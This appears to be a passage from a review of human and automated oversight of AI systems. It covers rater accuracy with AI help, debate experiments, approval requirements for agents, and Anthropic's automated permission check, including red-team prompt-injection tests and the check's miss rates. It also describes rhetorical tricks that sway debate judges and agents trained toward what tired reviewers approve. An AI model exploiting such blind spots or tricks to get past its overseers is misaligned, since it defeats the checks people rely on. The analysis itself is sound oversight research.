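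How well raters did also depended on what the AI showed them. On those 280 sentences, quotations and search results helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did better where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. This agrees with Irons and colleagues' finding that source passages exposed more errors than an AI's explanation did.

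The published accuracies imply that the AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, compared with about 43 errors among the sentences that went to people with the AI's evidence. So about three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that the arrangement never sends to a person. The benefit of sending uncertain cases to people is therefore limited by how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy.

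After more practice, individual raters' accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Still, sending those sentences to practised raters without AI assistance gave a total accuracy of 90.3%, higher than the AI alone achieved.

**Debate** is a more ambitious form of help in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The aim is for each system to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for only one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

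Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. About half of the judges who started out right gave up the correct answer when the adviser argued against it.

The comparison depends heavily on the adviser being wrong so often. The paper's figures imply that judges were right in about 84% of the sessions where the adviser was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to any adviser, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would beat debate. Debate is therefore most useful when there is a real chance that the AI is arguing for something false. For everyday questions to a good model, a single answer may help the judge more.

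Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger project with 507 people on obscure scientific and technical topics. They selected judges so that about half began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

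The debate group's improvement is real, but it only reached 57.6%, and guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply only 92 judges in that group, so its score isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also started about ten points lower than the adviser group, which gave it more room to improve.

Groups of judges who voted after a debate were the most accurate. They were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. But the judges in the pool from which Carro and colleagues formed these groups were already right 61.3% of the time individually, so most of the gain came from the debate. Voting added 1.2 points, or 4 when weighted by confidence, and discussion among the judges added nothing.

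Debate had mixed results for AI judges. When the judges weren't told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that wants to replace human judges with cheap AI ones can't assume that debate will make up for the cheap models' lower accuracy.

Debate also assumes that the better argument wins because it is true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeating an early claim to anchor the judge. Among 369 judges, a trick moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. So accuracy would be about 17 points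 lower when the wrong side used a trick than when the right side did.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect. They also used just four stories, and no trick had a significant effect by itself. If both debaters learned the tricks, the effects might partly cancel out. But a developer who trains debaters to win can't be sure they will win by being right. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with ratings.

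### How many approvals an agent needs

Agents are harder for people to review than chatbots because they take so many actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that supervising agents in real time can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using them.

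The Singapore document also suggests relaxing approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable, which takes a long record. If an agent takes *n* independent actions and none is harmful, one can be about 95% confident that its rate of harmful actions is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 harmless actions. If the only evidence that they were harmless is that a reviewer who notices 13.6% of harmful actions found none, the same record shows only that the rate is below about one in 1,400. An organisation with weak reviewers could easily conclude that its agent is safe because they missed the harm.

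Careful users also do more than sign off. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who anticipate an agent's likely mistakes, change its settings in advance and revise its plan before it starts. These steps lower *p*, the chance that the agent goes wrong, without raising the catch rate. Lowering *p* may be easier than spotting one bad command among hundreds.

### Designing agents around the reviewer

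Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make their reviewers worse at reviewing, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Applying Bainbridge's argument to agents, they say that people who only approve the work lose the skill and awareness they need to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves quickly, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training makes the agent produce more of what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then look even less closely. Wen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for one part of this loop, because training on a flawed measure of approval made errors harder to spot. No experiment covered here has followed the whole loop.

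Their remedy is to treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Many of their proposals resemble designs and working arrangements from earlier sections, including planted errors. Others are new here:

- Agents could finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together, so that the reviewer makes one considered decision.
- Employers could have someone who doesn't benefit from an output approve it, and drop targets that reward volume.
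- Reviewers could regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Software could record whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they say, returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. They also doubt that clearer explanations will be enough, since a reviewer who has stopped paying attention won't read them.

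Jain and colleagues' raters became more accurate with practice, which counts against the slogan. But many of them were researching claims themselves, which is quite different from clicking "approve". Perhaps people get better at review when it requires them to do the work themselves and worse when it doesn't. That would support the proposal for regular work without AI, though most of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other settings, and some of it relies on users' own reports.

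The proposals also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that slow them down and that recording reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance. Several of the measures they recommend have produced weak or mixed results in experiments, so an organisation that adopts them still needs to measure the catch rate.

### Moving routine approvals to an automated check

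Anthropic has instead replaced most prompts in its coding agent with an automated check. Its best evidence for this approach is the trial with 1,053 testers. Users may let an unsupervised agent do more, but at the trial's rates, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more of them got through than under manual approval. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated mode submit about 25% more pull requests, far less than an eightfold increase.

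Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three models with the automated mode on. But attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result.

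Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the check missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate fell to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check also missed about 2% of the attacks the earlier version had caught. Because these were deliberate attacks, these rates don't estimate how often the check misses in ordinary use.

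When the check wrongly allows an action, usually no person catches the mistake, because the user no longer sees the prompt and her *v* for that action is close to zero. Every user also has the same check, so its blind spots affect all of them, whereas a thousand careless people miss somewhat different things. Anyone who finds a command that the check misclassifies may be able to use it repeatedly until the developer fixes the check.

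The check can also fail by blocking safe actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it hands the decision to a person who may not have followed the work and wants it to continue.

Some protections work even if both the person and the check misjudge an action. Backups make a deletion reversible, and an agent without the password to a live database can't delete it. Anthropic's check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside site. To take one of these actions, the user must leave the automated mode or run the command herself.

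### Keeping people for rare, serious decisions

Even supporters of automated checks, including Anthropic, usually want a person to review the most serious actions. The cost formula supports this, since an hour-long check is worth doing if it might prevent a disaster. The best direct evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, where people outperformed an AI on 280 difficult sentences even though the AI was better overall.

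Reviewers can easily miss rare dangers, and they may be out of practice. Filtering helps with the first problem. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and an automated check flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones (Anthropic's figures from separate tests). A person who reviews only the flagged actions sees about 41 of every 10,000, and about one in 46 flagged actions is dangerous. She can spend several minutes on each and has much more reason to expect trouble.

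The catch rate depends on whether the reviewer can overrule the automated check. If either the reviewer or the check can stop an action, the trial's figures give a catch rate of 89.6%. If the reviewer can approve whatever the check has blocked, and behaves as the testers did, only 13% of dangerous commands stay blocked. Asking a person to confirm the check's decisions could then remove almost all of the protection it provides.

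A reviewer who has few cases, enough time and a warning that the check has flagged a command is much more likely to read it, so she might do far better than the testers did. Anthropic's trial didn't test people under those conditions. A company could do that by planting dangerous actions among the flagged ones, then counting how many of the planted actions its reviewers approve and how many safe actions they refuse.
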